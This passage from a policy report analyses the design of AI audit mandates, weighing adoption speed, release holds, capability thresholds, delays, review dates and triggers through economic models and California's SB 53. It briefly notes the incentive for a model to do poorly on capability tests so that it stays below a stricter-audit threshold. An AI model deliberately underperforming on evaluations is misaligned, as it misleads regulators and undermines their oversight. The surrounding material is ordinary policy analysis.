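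In one numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8 percent. The best policy in this example is to spread the new technology gradually. If it improves by 2.6 percent a year, against 2 percent for the old one, it should reach every sector after about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because its misuse would do more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits keep growing for so long. Private firms that count only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly.

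The result depends on large damages, which in the example are one to five times the output of the affected sector. When damages are small, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns just as quickly however many sectors use the technology. AI has already spread too widely for the 40-year figure to serve as a timetable. They don't model audits, but they say faster adoption may become the best policy if regulation can prevent misuse. An audit that prevented misuse would therefore be a reason to slow adoption less.

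*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using it and by waiting. Using it is risky because, in the model, nobody can scale it back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than society does. The regulator gets the best guarantee against the worst case by capping how far the firm can scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that privately learns of a danger can still go more slowly than the cap allows. The regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap. A yearly audit doesn't limit scale, but an auditor could check the scale the firm reports and supply evidence for revising the cap.

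Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that promises to limit both danger and delay. As in Gan's model of three racing labs, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator caps the risk at about 1 percent a month and promises that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 of the 30 months available, even if the lab used all its computing power for safety research. If this research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises.

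Gan finds one plan that can work, which is to devote all computing power to safety first and then follow the original development path. At the lowest productivity for which both promises hold, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. At the assumed productivity, they lose as little as 4.1 percent, depending on the version of the plan. These numbers rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and not on measurements. But they illustrate that a regulator with good evidence that safety research works could ask customers to give up much less. Auditors with access to a lab's experiments could provide some of that evidence.

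### The evidence dilemma

Ziosi et al. (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) call the choice between acting and waiting an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early law may entrench policies that don't work, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. Ziosi et al. think California's SB 53 partly resolves this dilemma. The law leaves developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies a role in verifying developers' claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, first set out this "trust but verify" approach.

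The dilemma is less severe for a law that produces evidence than for one that prescribes precautions, because a useless disclosure wastes only some staff time. But SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the state mostly sees what developers choose to write down. An audit mandate would add evidence that developers didn't select, but it would cost more.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes handling the dilemma much as software companies handle new products. Because research on AI risk could take decades to mature, he wants companies to try rough safety practices early, notice the problems and keep revising. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the first versions are and more on how often companies revise them. This is a good argument for starting audits before the method is perfect, but it is weaker for audits required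 by law, since a company can change its framework quickly while a legislature may take years to amend a statute.

Uncertainty doesn't lead everyone to the same policy. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, wrote that uncertainty was the most important fact for policymakers. He still opposed safety standards for frontier models at the time because he doubted policymakers could design them well. Two months later, he was recommending private verification of developers' safety claims. The two positions are compatible, since checking a claim takes much less foresight than deciding what every developer should do.

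### Designs that lower one risk without much raising the other

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and colleagues, recommends policies that a government would not much regret if the danger proved small. Its tests include whether a policy has low costs or clear benefits even if severe risks prove unlikely, targets only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and avoids putting careful labs at a disadvantage. A yearly audit of a few large developers comes close to passing these tests, but a hold on the release of every new model fails at least the test of low cost. Several design choices can bring an audit mandate closer to passing.

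**Narrow coverage** keeps the total cost down and spares companies for which an audit would be a serious expense. But small developers are the least able to pay for the harm they cause, so an exemption based on revenue leaves out some of the developers that most need auditing. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the California report proposed thresholds that officials can update and that are also based on a model's capabilities and its number of commercial users. Such thresholds could cover a small lab with a dangerous model, though companies would find it harder to predict whether the law applied to them.

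A legislature can avoid most of the cost of delay by starting with periodic audits and no release holds. It can add a hold later, but only if the extra benefit justifies the extra cost. In the $100 billion illustration, the hold adds $250 million a year to the cost of the audit. Even if incentives had certainly failed, the hold would have to close three-quarters of the gap, beyond whatever the audit closed, to justify that cost. The drawback of periodic audits is that an auditor who comes once a year might reach a dangerous model many months after its release. That risk is tolerable if the developer can withdraw or repair the model, but much harder to accept if the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A legislature might therefore reasonably impose a hold on models with published weights first.

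**Assurance that rises with capability**, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, reserves the most expensive audits for the models that could do the most harm. Stein and colleagues similarly argue that an audit's quality should take priority over its speed and cost when risks are uncertain and outsiders could suffer badly. But this approach depends on measuring capability, and a developer just below the threshold for a stricter audit benefits if its model does poorly on the test. Less capable models would also get only the shallow audits that are most likely to give false assurance.

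**A delayed start** gives auditors and standard-setters time to prepare. Suppose q is 50 percent and audits that began today would capture only 5 percent of the possible gain (e = 5 percent). The audits would gain about $8 million a year and cost $10 million. If two years of preparation raised e to 30 percent, the same audits would gain about $50 million a year. Illinois has chosen such a delay. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for independent evaluators. But during a delay, the public gives up whatever protection the early audits would have provided. The delay is also wasted if auditors can learn only by auditing, which is a reason to run pilot audits in the meantime.

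Review dates make a mistaken law easier to correct, which in the 20-year example was worth more than $100 million compared with a permanent mandate. Legislators also have to decide what happens if they miss the date. If the mandate lapses automatically, as the audit duty in the Great American AI Act would have, deadlock in Congress can end a mandate that is working, whereas automatic continuation can preserve a useless one. For a $10 million audit, wrongly ending the mandate costs far more than wrongly keeping it, so it should continue by default. For the two-week hold in the $100 billion illustration, wrongly keeping it costs more, so it should lapse. Either way, auditors may hesitate to train staff for a requirement that could disappear in three years.

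**Triggers** limit the costly measures to cases where there is a specific reason for them. Brundage and colleagues want a major release or a serious incident to prompt a review, alongside periodic audits and automated monitoring. Fist and colleagues would define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work once it does. If a trigger imposed the two-week hold in one year out of ten, the mandate's average yearly cost would fall from $260 million to $35 million. The mandate would then be worth its cost if q exceeded about 10 percent, provided the trigger caught nearly all the releases that deserved a hold.

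A trigger that depends on an incident comes too late if the first incident is catastrophic, and it gives developers a reason to record a break-in as a minor fault. A trigger based on a dangerous ability can act earlier, but only if someone tests for that ability before release and reports the result honestly.
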